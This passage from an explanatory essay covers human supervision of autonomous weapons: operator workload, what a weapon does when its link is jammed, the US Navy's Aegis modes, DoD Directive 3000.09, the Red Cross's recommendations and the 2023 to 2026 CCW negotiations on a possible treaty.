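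Suppose one operator supervises 50 munitions that each see 20 vehicles an hour, so that the 1,000 encounters in the earlier example all happen within an hour. She would have less than a minute for each of the 67 or so flags. Even if she judged every flag perfectly, the munitions would still attack any of the 30 missed vehicles that looked like targets.

When the link fails, the weapon needs a rule for what to do next. Schieman observes that soldiers who lose contact can often work out what their commander would want, and that it would be quite wrong to trust something like Captor to do so. The safe rule is to hold fire, which has the drawback described in the section on confidence thresholds. But the enemy can then disable the weapon by jamming its radio, so an army under heavy jamming will be tempted to let its weapons continue without contact. The army would then lose the operator's judgement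 when it could no longer see what the weapons were about to attack.

With missiles, there may be no time to consult a person. Schieman describes how the US Navy handles this with Aegis, the combat system the Vincennes carried. Against distant threats, Aegis generally recommends targets and a person decides. The navy reserves the fully automatic mode for last-ditch defence, when a person would be too slow and an incoming missile looks very different from a passing airliner. This division is sensible, but it works because the targets that leave no time for a human decision are also the hardest to mistake for something else. On land, a launcher about to fire may leave just as little time and still look like a drilling rig.

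### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as US policy in May 2026. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

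The directive's rule resembles the limits condition in requiring a weapon to stop at a boundary. But the weapon needs only a clock and a satellite receiver to detect that its time has run out or that it has left its area. These would not detect an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a drilling rig, that appears within the permitted time and area. One could read "other constraints" as covering unfamiliar vehicles, but the directive does not explain how the weapon would detect them.

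The International Committee of the Red Cross puts more weight on what users can predict. In May 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Everyone can predict that Wood's anti-radiation missile will fly at the strongest transmitter, but the user also needs to be able to predict what that transmitter will be. The Red Cross's recommendations for the weapons it would still allow address this problem. They include limits on duration, area and scale, use only against objects that are military by nature, and use only where there are no civilians. The Red Cross also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off. These rules would permit something like a Phalanx at sea and forbid the munition over the road. They would probably also forbid Wood's trench system, because the Red Cross opposes autonomous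 weapons that target people.

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should train operators. According to Kahn and colleagues, a provisional text from May 2025 would also have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Both texts fit the view that the commander and operator supply the knowledge the weapon lacks.

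Shortly before the November 2026 conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that states would discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The states reached agreement on 21 November, a day after the meeting was due to end. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that they opened a path towards an international pact, and that most of them wanted binding rules while the United States and Russia were reluctant. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from those two countries.

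If a future agreement follows the earlier drafts, it will mostly regulate where, when and how long people may use these weapons. A commander could then comply by tightly restricting the munition's use, even if the munition cannot recognise a drilling rig as something new.
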